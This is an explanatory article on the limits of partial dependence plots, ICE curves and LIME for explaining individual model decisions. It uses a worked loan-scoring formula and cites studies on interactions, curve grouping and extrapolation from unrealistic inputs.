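# Explaining individual decisions after training: the limits of partial dependence plots, ICE curves and LIME

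## What is an explanation produced after training?

Partial dependence plots, individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and LIME are methods for explaining how a machine-learning model behaves after it has been trained. Without examining the model's internals, an analyst feeds it inputs, records the outputs, and summarises them in a form people can understand, such as a curve or a short list of weights. Interest in these methods comes from settings where a model's output affects someone's life. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report by the US standards agency NIST, gives medical diagnosis, loan applications and jail sentences as examples. It adds that some laws already require information about the reasoning behind decisions, including automated ones.

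### Models that people can read, and models they cannot

A model of this kind is a function that turns a list of features into a prediction. Features are input variables, such as a person's income, a word in an email or a patch of an image, and the prediction may be a category, a probability or a number. As Molnar (2022) describes in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, a training algorithm searches a family of candidate functions for one that makes small errors on past examples with known answers, and the developers then measure its errors on examples they kept aside. This process doesn't take into account whether a person could follow the function, unless the developers deliberately restrict the family of candidates.

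When they do restrict it, the result can be very simple. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a scorecard for the risk of arrest within three years of leaving prison. An algorithm derived it from data, yet it has only five lines. Four add a point each (three for earlier arrests of various kinds, one for release between the ages of 18 and 24), and the fifth subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A small table converts the total into a risk. Somebody who leaves prison at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 points, a risk of 73.1%. At 45, the same record scores 0 points, a risk of 26.9%. These figures need no separate explanation because the scorecard contains everything that went into them.

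A deep neural network offers nothing comparable. Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025) notes that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no reader could trace. Such a model is a black box, a term Rudin uses both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one whose owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Methods that explain a model from outside treat both kinds alike, because they require only permission to submit inputs and see outputs. A refused applicant without that permission cannot run any of them.

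Readability is also a matter of degree. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, which a person can easily follow with five features but not with a thousand. *Methods Overview* would apply the label "entirely interpretable" only to the very simplest models, if any.

### A loan application worked by hand

To show what averages can hide, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, used a formula short enough to fit on one line. Their three variables have no particular meaning. Give them names from lending, drop the random noise in the original, and the formula can serve as a lender's model of the return on a loan:

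f = 0.2 × tenure − 5 × amount + 10 × amount (the last term only if security ≥ 0)

Tenure is how long the applicant has been a customer, amount is the size of the loan, and security is the value of the collateral. Each runs from −1, the lowest value, to 1, the highest, with everything in between equally likely. A security of 0 therefore means middling collateral and not an absence of it. The features are also independent, so that knowing the size of a loan gives no hint about its collateral. (Real loan books are probably not like this.)

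One applicant has tenure 0.8, amount 0.8 and security 0.3. The predicted return is 0.16 − 4 + 8 = 4.16. If the lender approves every loan with a positive prediction, it approves this one. It would refuse the loan if security were below 0, because the last term would then be 0 and the prediction would be 0.16 − 4 = −3.84.

The approval depends on a large loan and good collateral together. With the same collateral but an amount of −0.8, the prediction is again −3.84. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. Each extra unit of amount adds 5 to the prediction for well-secured loans and subtracts 5 for weakly secured ones. Tenure hardly matters, since it can shift the prediction by at most 0.2 in either direction.

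Because we can read this formula, unlike a real black box, we can use it to test an explanation method. We hide the formula from the method, have the method explain the applicant's 4.16, and compare the explanation with the formula.

### Explaining from the outside

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training by a method separate from the model. The three methods are also model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a collection of decision trees or the lender's formula. According to Molnar, most model-agnostic methods take some data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate them. A lender that replaces its model can use the same method to compare the old model with the new one. However, the method can detect only what shows up in the outputs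 for the inputs that somebody tried.

Friedman (2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, the oldest of the three methods, in *Greedy function approximation*. It shows the model's average output, over everyone in the data, as one feature takes each of its values in turn. Goldstein and colleagues separated this average into ICE curves, each of which shows the output for one case as the feature varies and that case's other features stay fixed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, to the complex model's outputs around a single case. The surrogate's weights are the explanation.

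A partial dependence plot is a global explanation because it describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. LIME is local because it concerns one prediction. ICE curves can be either, since one curve describes one applicant and the curves for all applicants together describe the model. According to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), global explanations mainly concern developers, validators and regulators, while an individual customer asking about a credit decision needs a local one.

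Global and local explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. In the lender's formula, for example, security is decisive for a great many applicants, but for someone whose amount is exactly 0, both terms that contain the amount disappear, so security makes no difference and only tenure is left. A global ranking that put security near the top would be correct about the model but useless to that applicant. Even at the global level, Friedman expected his plots to give only helpful clues, and he wrote that a collection of them "can seldom provide a comprehensive depiction" of a model.

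### Fidelity, accuracy and understanding

People who ask whether an explanation is good may be asking whether it matches the model, whether the model matches the world, or whether they understand the explanation. A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats it as an accuracy score in which the black box's own outputs count as the correct answers. Ordinary accuracy compares the model's predictions with what actually happened, such as whether a borrower repaid. Both can be given as percentages, so they are easy to confuse. A surrogate could reproduce 95% of the outputs of a model that predicts no better than chance. Phillips and colleagues call the two measures "explanation accuracy" and "decision accuracy", and point out that a system's decision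 may be right or wrong whether or not the explanation describes it correctly.

Rudin describes a case in which researchers found that their neural network for X-ray images was using the word "portable" in the pictures, which referred to the type of X-ray machine. An explanation that highlighted this word would have had high fidelity. A doctor could have learned something important about the model from it, but nothing about what was wrong with the patient.

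Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect fidelity and perfect accuracy together would not amount to knowledge of the world. A fidelity check compares the explanation with the model, and an accuracy check compares the model's predictions with outcomes. Neither check examines how the outcomes come about, and a model can predict them well from correlations that are not causal. Oh and Jin are writing about scientific models, from which researchers hope to learn about mechanisms, but the argument also applies to credit. Suppose the lender's formula forecasts returns perfectly. Someone who wants a large loan and lifts their security from below 0 to above it will raise the prediction. An explanation of the formula cannot establish whether the extra collateral makes that person more likely to repay,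 because that depends on how borrowers behave.

Whether an explanation is understood depends on who is reading it. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who presents the same finding to a colleague, an undergraduate and family, with less detail each time. A full, accurate account may lose most readers, but shortening it to make it clear may leave out much of what the system does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only up to about seven rules, which would leave little room for detail with any audience.

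Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, divides the reader's side further into whether an explanation seems coherent and whether it helps the reader do something, such as decide when to rely on the model. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. For example, an applicant refused by a bank can judge whether its letter makes sense, but not whether it is true unless she has access to the model.

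### Why a complete match is normally out of reach

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases only a full description of the model would be completely faithful to it. Rudin explains why this is so, arguing that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.

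The lender's formula shows where an explanation can differ from the model. Suppose the explanation of the applicant's approval is "the prediction is 0.2 times tenure plus 5 times amount". This rule gives exactly the model's output for the half of applicants with security of 0 or more, but is wrong by ten times the amount for the rest. For an applicant with the same tenure and amount but security below 0, the rule would give 4.16, an approval, while the model would give −3.84, a refusal. The only way to correct the rule is to add the condition about security, which turns it back into the full formula. That formula is easy to read with three features, but for a network with millions of weights, the corrected explanation would be as unreadable as the network.

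Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that someone who cannot know whether a given explanation is correct cannot trust it or the black box it explains. That seems too strong as a general rule. A loan officer who knew that the two-term rule fails when security is below 0 could safely use it above 0. But the objection is strong for someone who has a single explanation and doesn't know where it fails. Ribeiro and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that an explanation match the model in the vicinity of the case being explained, which they call local fidelity. The size of that vicinity then matters a great deal. For the applicant with security 0.3, the two-term rule is perfect if the vicinity stays above 0 but badly wrong if it extends below.

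Agreement in outputs has another weakness, because two functions can produce similar outputs from different features. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, but does not use race. A surrogate that uses race could imitate this model fairly well, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The lending example avoids this problem only because its features are independent, so none can act as a proxy for another.

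Partial dependence plots and ICE curves use no surrogate and plot the model's own outputs, either averaged or one case at a time. For this reason, *Methods Overview* considers single-case curves very useful for justifying a prediction. It is more doubtful about LIME and SHAP because each places a kind of second model on top of the first. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The weakness of the curves is that they can leave out other factors in a decision. The applicant's ICE curve for amount would be a straight line rising by 5 per unit, exactly right at every point, but it would not show that the approval also depended on the collateral.

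## What do partial dependence plots and ICE curves show about one decision?

Partial dependence plots (PDPs) and ICE curves come out of the same calculation, since the PDP is the average of everyone's ICE curves.

### How to calculate the curves

Take the amount of the loan as the feature of interest. Its partial dependence at the value a is the model's average output if the amount were a for everybody and the other features varied as they do among all applicants:

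PD(a) = E[f(tenure, a, security)]

E is the expected value, an average over the tenure and security of the whole population of applicants, not only those who ask for a loan of size a. The average can therefore include combinations of loan size, tenure and security that no real applicant has.

In practice, the analyst has N cases instead of a population. To estimate one point, the analyst sets the amount to *a* in all N cases, leaves the other features unchanged, queries the model once per case and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this for a grid of amounts and joins the points with a line. Common grids are equally spaced values, quantiles, and values picked at random from the data (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*).

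Here is the calculation for four applicants and three amounts. Applicant 1 is the one whose loan the lender's formula approved.

| Applicant | Tenure | Security | Output at amount −1 | Output at amount 0 | Output at amount 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −4.84 | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −5.08 | −0.08 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 5.04 | 0.04 | −4.96 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 4.88 | −0.12 | −5.12 |
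| Average | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each applicant's row is an ICE curve, and the bottom row is the PDP.

A PDP takes N queries for every point on the grid, or 12 for this table. With 1,000 cases and 20 grid points, it takes 20,000 queries. Goldstein and colleagues use every observed value as a grid point, which raises the number to a million. On the 20-point grid, a single applicant's curve takes only 20 queries because it doesn't average over other cases. Measuring the interactions within every possible set of features takes far more queries. By the naive method that *Woodelf++* (2026) describes, ten features and 1,000 cases would take about a billion. *Woodelf++* offers a faster algorithm, but it works only for ensembles of decision trees.

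### Flat plots for the features that matter

In the table, the average stays at 0 although every applicant's output changes by 10. The same happens across the whole population of the lending example. Half the applicants have security of 0 or more, so the last term of the formula adds 10a for half of them, or 5a on average, which cancels the −5a. Tenure averages 0, so the PDP for amount is a flat line at 0. The PDP for security is also flat, because the amount averages 0 and both terms that contain it drop out. Only the PDP for tenure has a slope, rising from −0.2 to 0.2.

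Tenure accounts for about 0.16% of the variance in the predictions, but someone who saw only these three plots would conclude that the lender decides on tenure alone. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy proposed in 2018 to measure a feature's importance by how much its PDP varies. On that measure, tenure would come first, and amount and security would score zero. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes the measure and warns that a feature that affects predictions mainly through interactions can have a flat PDP and still be very important.

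Trained models behave the same way as the formula itself. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy cases from their version of the formula and trained a model made of many small decision trees on them. The PDP had no meaningful slope for the variable that stands for amount here. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) used a similar formula with larger coefficients and a different kind of tree model, and the resulting plot was also almost flat.

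A PDP with a clear slope can be just as wrong about an individual. Suppose that 80% of the lender's applicants had good collateral instead of half. The PDP for amount would then rise by 3 per unit, even though each applicant's own slope is either 5 or −5. Raising the share to 90% would change the PDP's slope to 4 without changing the model or any existing decision, because the slope depends partly on who else is in the data.

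A feature's average effect can have the opposite sign to its effect in some individual cases. Goldstein and colleagues trained a neural network to predict tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The partial dependence plot for pH rises steadily, but for many low-alcohol wines the predicted score falls as pH increases.

### When the average is exact

A PDP gives the right shape for every individual if the feature does not interact with any other. The model is then a sum:

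f = g(feature) + h(other features)

Here g and h can be any functions. Averaging over the other features leaves g unchanged and turns h into a constant. One person's ICE curve is g plus that person's value of h, so it has the same shape as the PDP at a different height.

Tenure enters the lender's formula in this way, even though the other two features interact. Its PDP is 0.2 × tenure, and the applicant's own curve is 0.2 × tenure + 4. The PDP correctly shows that a fall in tenure from 0.8 to −1 would lower this applicant's prediction by 0.36. But at a tenure of 0.8, the PDP's value is 0.16, while the applicant's prediction is 4.16. So even in the best case, a PDP can explain a change in someone's prediction but not the prediction itself, and it doesn't show whether the applicant was well above the approval threshold or just below it.

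Plotting two features together can show an interaction between them. The joint PDP for amount and security equals the lender's formula without the tenure term. At the applicant's values it gives 4.00, only 0.16 below the model's output. But the analyst has to know which pair to plot, and ten features make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950. An interaction among three features can still be hidden by the averaging. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, advises plotting one or two features at a time because people cannot take in more.

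Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic can at least help detect when a PDP hides something. As Herbinger and colleagues define it, the statistic is the share of the variance in a model's predictions that comes from one feature's interactions with all the others. For amount in the lending example, it would be 0.998 out of a possible 1, so the flat PDP can't be trusted. Intermediate values are harder to use because there is no accepted threshold for a strong interaction.

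### The applicant's own curves

ICE curves avoid the problem by leaving out the averaging. For the amount, one applicant's curve is:

ICE(a) = f(applicant's tenure, a, applicant's security)

ICE curves are also called ceteris paribus profiles, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The tutorial *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* recommends them because a complex model may behave differently around one case than it does overall, especially where there are few similar cases.

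For the applicant with tenure 0.8 and security 0.3, the curve for amount is 0.16 + 5a. It rises from −4.84 at the smallest loan to 5.16 at the largest, and crosses 0 at an amount of −0.032. Under this model, the lender would refuse this person any smaller loan, which seems a strange policy. The curve for security is a step, at −3.84 for values below 0 and 4.16 from 0 upwards. The curve for tenure rises only from 3.8 to 4.2, so changing tenure alone could not have led to a refusal.

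These three curves explain the approval much better than the PDPs do. The only PDP with a slope was the one for tenure, and tenure was the only feature that could not have changed the decision.

The points on an ICE curve are the model's outputs, so the curve is correct at every value the analyst has tested. The lines between the points can be wrong. On a grid of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the applicant's curve for security would seem to climb gradually from −0.5 to 0, although the model's output jumps at 0. A finer grid makes this error smaller.

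The more serious limitation is that the curves cover few of the possible applicants, because each curve changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. With 20 values for each of the lender's three features, there are 8,000 possible applicants. The applicant's three curves pass through only 58 of them, or 0.7%. With ten features, the fraction would be practically zero.

What lies off the curves can matter. According to the applicant's curves, cutting the amount to −0.8 or lowering security to −0.3 would each lead to a refusal. It would be natural to infer that doing both is at least as bad, but the prediction for a small loan with weak collateral is 0.16 + 4 = 4.16, exactly the same as for the original application. (Curves can also miss a joint effect by staying flat, as they do for someone who meets both conditions of a rule that requires only one.)

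ICE curves do not rank the features either. If an analyst ranked them by the vertical change in each curve, the order would depend on the range of the grid. Here the change is 10 for amount, 8 for security and 0.4 for tenure, but if the lender considered only amounts between 0.5 and 1, the change for amount would be 2.5, less than for security. For a model with 40 features, the analyst would have 40 plots for each applicant, and the method gives no guidance about which to look at first.

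The curves are of little use for text and images. A word may vary only in whether it is present, so its curve has two points. An image has too many pixels for anyone to look at a curve for each, and changing a single pixel would rarely alter the output much. Britton (2019) restricts VINE, a method for grouping ICE curves, to tabular data and notes that what counts as a feature is very different for text and images.

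### Comparing one curve with the others

An analyst needs to plot many ICE curves together, not just the applicant's, to see whether a feature affects the applicant's prediction differently from other people's. Parallel curves mean that the feature has the same effect on everyone, while curves that diverge or cross mean that it interacts with something else. In the lending example, the curves for tenure are parallel, but the curves for amount form an X because some rise and others fall.

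Differences in height can make this hard to see. The curves for tenure all rise by 0.4, but they start anywhere between about −5 and 5, so on a plot they would look like a thick stack of almost flat lines. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre the curves. They choose a reference value, preferably the lowest or highest in the data, and subtract each curve's height at that value from the whole curve. All the curves then start or end at 0. Centred at −1, the curves for tenure merge into a single line from 0 to 0.4. The curves for amount become two lines, one from 0 to 10 and one from 0 to −10.

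They also centred the curves for a model of Boston-area house prices, using the age of the homes in a neighbourhood as the feature. The PDP was nearly flat, but the centred curves showed that greater age raised the predicted price in some neighbourhoods and lowered it in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. When they coloured the curves by number of rooms, the rising ones mostly belonged to neighbourhoods with larger homes.

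Centring removes the actual level of the prediction, which matters when explaining a single decision. The applicant's centred curve for amount runs from 0 to 10 and never goes below 0, so it no longer shows that the lender would refuse the smallest loans. It is better to use centred curves to compare people and the original curve to explain the outcome.

Derivative ICE curves plot the slope of each ICE curve. If the feature has no interactions, the derivative curves coincide. If it has interactions, the derivative curves spread apart at the feature values where those interactions occur. For amount in the lender's formula, the slope is 5 or −5 throughout. For security, it is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps up for large loans and down for small ones. Goldstein and colleagues found this pattern in their trained model, with nearly all the variation between −0.025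 and 0.025. In the housing model, age made almost no difference below about 60, but above it some slopes were positive and others negative. Because calculating slopes exaggerates small wiggles, their software smooths the curves first.

When ICE curves cross, the model contains an interaction that may not exist in the real world. The clinical tutorial *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that apparent differences between patients can come from noise, limited data or overfitting, where the model learns accidents of its training data. An applicant asking why the lender approved the loan needs to know about an interaction even if it is spurious, because the model used it, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs the interaction to be real.

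### The depression trial

Goldstein and colleagues analysed data from a clinical trial of depression treatments. The 156 patients they studied had received either cognitive therapy (a form of one-to-one counselling) or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, where a lower score means less depression. An analysis that assumed the same treatment effect for every patient had found no statistically significant difference between the treatments.

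They trained a flexible model on the treatment and 37 other features, including age, income and medical history. With two treatments, each patient's ICE curve has two points, the model's predicted score under therapy and its predicted score on the drug. One of the two is always hypothetical, since no patient received both treatments.

The PDP for treatment was flat, but after centring, the individual curves ranged from −3 to +3 points. Goldstein and colleagues call this range highly clinically significant, and it is almost 20% of the spread in the patients' actual scores. The model predicted that some patients would do clearly better on paroxetine and others clearly better with therapy, and these opposite effects cancelled out in the average. It generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried patients.

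To check that the interaction was more than noise, they used a visual test. They simulated 19 datasets in which treatment had the same effect on everyone, retrained the model on each, and placed the real plot among the 19 simulated ones. If there were no real interaction, a viewer would pick out the real plot by chance one time in 20. They judged that it stood out clearly, but they do not report trying the test on independent viewers.

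The trial convincingly shows that a flat PDP can hide large differences between individual predictions, but it is a much weaker guide to treating patients. The model explained about 40% of the variation in scores among the patients it was trained on, and models nearly always predict their training data better than new data.

### Grouping similar curves

ICE plots become hard to read with hundreds of cases. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) mentions this "spaghetti plot" problem and also objects that ICE curves do not show whether a model adds its features or multiplies them. That objection is slightly overstated, because parallel curves do indicate that the model adds. Crossing curves, however, do not show the type of interaction or which other feature is involved. For example, the curves for amount form an X, but they do not show that the other feature is security.

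The simplest remedy is to draw a separate PDP for each group that might matter. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* does this for a model that predicts whether a penguin is female. Across all penguins, a higher body mass makes "female" less likely. When the plot is split by species, this holds for Adelie and Gentoo penguins, but mass makes little difference for Chinstraps. Here the analyst already suspected that species was important, but several researchers have tried to find the groups automatically.

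For each feature, Britton's VINE clusters ICE curves with similar slopes. It then finds the single yes-or-no condition on another feature that best separates each cluster from the rest, and merges clusters with nearly the same condition. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the PDP for the hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE identified weekends and holidays as a group with much weaker peaks.

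Britton then measured how well the plots could reproduce the model's predictions. A program read each feature's contribution off its curve, added the contributions and compared the total with the model's output. VINE's group curves did better than PDPs on all three datasets. Surprisingly, a case's own ICE curves were barely better than PDPs on two of the three. Britton suspects that the individual curves are unstable where the model extrapolates.

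Another, simpler reason is probably that ICE curves are not meant to be added up as shares of the prediction. Measured from the average of each curve, this applicant's amount contributes 4, security 4 and tenure 0.16. Each curve is correct, but the total is 8.16, almost twice the actual prediction of 4.16, because the interaction between amount and security appears in both of their curves.

In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) criticise VINE for making the analyst choose the number of clusters. In their test, two clusters gave sensible groups, but when they started from five, some of the final groups still mixed curves of quite different shapes. A person can also meet the conditions for two groups or for none. In Britton's evaluation, the program averaged the groups when a person fitted two and used the ordinary PDP when a person fitted none.

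REPID instead starts by looking for the conditions that separate the curves. It tries splitting the cases at every value of every other feature and measures how far the centred ICE curves are from their group's average. It keeps the split with the smallest total squared distance and repeats the process within each group. In the lending example, every centred curve for amount is 5 away from the average at the largest loan. Splitting by tenure would not change that. Splitting at a security of 0 puts all the rising curves in one group and all the falling ones in the other, which reduces the distance to 0. This gives two PDPs, one rising and one falling, each labelled with the condition on security that was missing from the applicant's curve for amount.

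REPID has to find new groups for every feature it examines. GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues introduced the following year, can find one set of groups for several features together. It also works with other kinds of effect plot.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method in this line and shows that VINE, REPID, GADGET and several related methods are special cases of one procedure, which looks for regions of the data where different explanations agree. The procedure can be used to reduce the gap between ICE curves and the PDP. On the bicycle data, with a model built from many decision trees, a single split left 30% of the original gap, two rounds of splitting left 12%, and three rounds, which can produce up to eight groups, left 4%. For a neural network, the figures were 26%, 10% and 3%. These gaps were measured on cases that weren't used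 to choose the groups, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

### How well a group's curve represents one person

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio prove that if the remaining distance within a group is zero, every member's centred curve is identical to the group's average, so the group's curve can be used in place of any member's. The lending example meets this condition after one split, but real data seldom will.

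Their example from the *Titanic* is more typical. They trained a model on 891 passengers to predict who survived, then used REPID to examine the effect of age. The ordinary PDP falls until about age 20 and then levels off, but the curves for the separate groups differ greatly. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between infancy and their twenties, while for women with expensive tickets or in the higher classes it is high at every age.

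Grouping the curves removed 64% of the variation among them. This measure uses squared distances, so the remaining 36% means that a typical passenger's curve was still 60% as far from its group's average as it had been from the average for everyone. The group curves are a fair summary of how the model uses age, but they don't reliably show what it does for a particular passenger.

More splitting would help, but it would leave more groups to read about, and it works less well for some interactions. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues say that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do at the lender's threshold. Suppose the lender's formula used 5 × amount × security instead, so that the effect of amount grew gradually with security. The applicant, with security of 0.3, would have a slope of 1.5. Splitting at 0 would put this applicant in a group with an average slope of 2.5.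 Even with eight equal groups, the average slope in the applicant's group would be 1.875.

Anyone who can query the model has no reason to accept such an approximation, because the applicant's exact curve takes 20 queries. The group is useful for the condition that comes with it. An applicant who cannot query the model might have only a group curve that the lender had published. That curve would be much more useful with a figure for how much the members of the group differ.

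*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that when two features are strongly correlated, a method of this kind may split on either of them. Both splits can separate the curves correctly, even though the model may respond to only one of the features. In the depression trial, marital status could be standing in for age or income. A doctor with access to the model could look into this for a particular patient with four queries, asking for the predicted score under each treatment with the patient recorded as married and then as unmarried. If the difference between the treatments stayed the same, it would have to come from something else in that patient's record.

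## What happens when a method tests inputs that do not occur?

Changing a patient's record from married to unmarried produces another plausible patient, but many of the altered records behind PDPs, ICE curves and LIME explanations are much less plausible. If an analyst shuffles each column of a dataset separately, the new records may include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, examples that Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) cite in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. A model still returns an output for a retired child, but that output is an extrapolation because the input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

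### Why the methods leave the data

An ICE curve changes one feature and holds the others fixed, so some of its queries may be combinations that never occur. A PDP averages over the same queries, and Molnar and colleagues point out that unrealistic combinations count as much as realistic ones. LIME alters several features at once. For tabular data, it usually draws each feature separately, with numbers drawn from a normal distribution and categories according to their frequency, so features that are correlated in the data are no longer correlated in the altered copies.

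This does little harm when the features are independent, as they have been in the lending example so far. Now suppose that amount and security always have the same sign. People with good collateral ask for large loans, people with weak collateral ask for small ones, and all combinations within those two groups are equally likely. For everyone who actually applies, the lender's formula then gives the same result as a simpler model that ignores collateral:

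g = 0.2 × tenure + 5 × |amount|

Here |amount| is the amount with any minus sign removed. The two models would score the same on any accuracy test that uses real applicants, so the training data give no reason to prefer either.

The ICE curves of the two models are nevertheless very different. Both models predict 4.16 for the applicant. If the amount falls to −0.8, the lender's formula gives −3.84, a refusal, while the simpler model still gives 4.16. The curve for security has a step in one model and is flat in the other. The PDP for amount is flat for the lender's formula but V-shaped for the simpler model. Each curve is correct for its own model. But the curves differ only because the models give different predictions for small loans with good collateral and large loans with weak collateral, and nobody in the data has such a loan.

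### A curve that rises where there are no data

Goldstein and colleagues deliberately created such a gap. They generated 1,000 cases with two features between −1 and 1, leaving out every case in which both were positive. The outcome was ten times the square of the first feature, plus 1 if the second was at least 0, plus a little noise. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and drew ICE curves for the first feature.

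For cases where the second feature is positive, the curves keep rising roughly with the square of the first feature as it goes above 0, although the forest had no training data there. A decision tree that splits on the first feature but not the second can easily produce this pattern, because it applies what it learned from one group to the other.

In this example, the extrapolation happens to match the formula that generated the data. But a formula that differed only in the empty quarter would have produced the same training data, and therefore the same curves. Goldstein and colleagues also expect other algorithms to extrapolate differently.

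The same thing happened in their model of white wines, where the pH curves of many low-alcohol wines fall and then rise. There were no low-alcohol wines at the pH values where the curves rise, and Goldstein and colleagues think the model probably carried over the trend from high-alcohol wines.

### What correlation does to the explanations

Ordinary correlation between features can also leave large gaps in the data. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 cases in which two features were almost equal and the outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. Computing the PDP for the first feature at 0.3 requires combining 0.3 with every value of the second feature, including values near 1 that never occur with it. Apley trained a decision tree on these data, and its PDP for the first feature was much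 too high at low values because the tree overestimated the outcome where the first feature was low and the second was high.

Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 newly generated datasets. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as the noise allowed, but many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. High predictive accuracy does not ensure accurate PDPs here, because the cases used to measure it come from the same narrow band as the training data.

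Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argued in 2021 that altering correlated features separately forces a model to extrapolate. They focused mainly on permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. In their simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, and the first five had equal weights. As they increased the correlation between the first two, permutation importance tended to rank those two higher in machine-learning models, even though the weights had not changed.

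Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with 2,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9. A random forest again exaggerated the importance of the two correlated features, but a linear model and a neural network gave them about the same importance as without correlation. The linear model had an advantage because the correct formula was a weighted sum everywhere, including where there were no data. How much extrapolation distorts the results therefore depends on both the correlation and the model's predictions where data are missing.

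Borgonovo and colleagues found a much more extreme case when they explained individual house prices with SHAP, which relies on the same kind of query as a PDP. Their model was a linear regression with interactions, and it explained about 92% of the variance in the prices of houses not used to train it. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, on a scale where the average is about 22.5, SHAP gave the property tax a contribution of 448. For one of the queries used to calculate this contribution, the model had predicted a price of about −1000.

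A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price outside their range, such as −1000. This may also make its errors harder to notice than an obviously absurd value like 448.

### How many altered copies are unrealistic?

Burger (2026) measured this in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, starting with two artificial features with a correlation of 0.95. Burger chose 30 cases and made 400 altered copies of each at three sizes of random noise. One method added noise to the two features independently, and the other gave the noise the same correlation as the features. A copy counted as improbable if it was in a region as sparse as those containing the most unusual 10% of genuine cases.

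| Size of noise, in standard deviations | Improbable copies, independent noise | Improbable copies, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 66.8% | 17.7% |

Real data gave similar results. In a breast cancer dataset, mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998. With independent noise, 66.4% of the copies were unusual, compared with 11.7% when Burger kept the correlation. For radius and texture, whose correlation is only 0.31, the figures were 7.5% and 7.3%.

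Improbable records can still be possible, so Burger tested separately for impossible ones, using five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records. The rules were that age, capital gains and capital losses cannot be negative and that weekly working hours must be between 0 and 168. Burger made 5,000 copies of each of 250 people's records. Independent noise broke at least one rule in 72.9% of the copies, and noise that kept the correlations between features did so in 73.2%.

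Keeping the correlations didn't help because the random noise still produced impossible values. For someone with no capital gains or losses, the noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in about 75% of copies. When Burger instead drew whole records from the 150 most similar people in the training data, none of those records broke a rule.

LIME's own sampler broke a rule in only 0.21% of cases, but this test used a different set of six features. Four were categories, such as occupation, and the other two were numbers, age and weekly hours. The rate would probably have been much higher if capital gains and losses had been included, because LIME also draws numbers from bell curves. A separate check flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records.

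These percentages measure the quality of the copies, not the quality of the explanation. Burger notes that a surrogate fitted to unrealistic copies may still be accurate, and that an analyst may want such copies in order to test how a model handles strange inputs. But someone reading the explanation would need to know that this was the purpose. (It is also possible to build a model so that such explanations hide what it relies on.)

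### Marking the part of a curve that has data behind it

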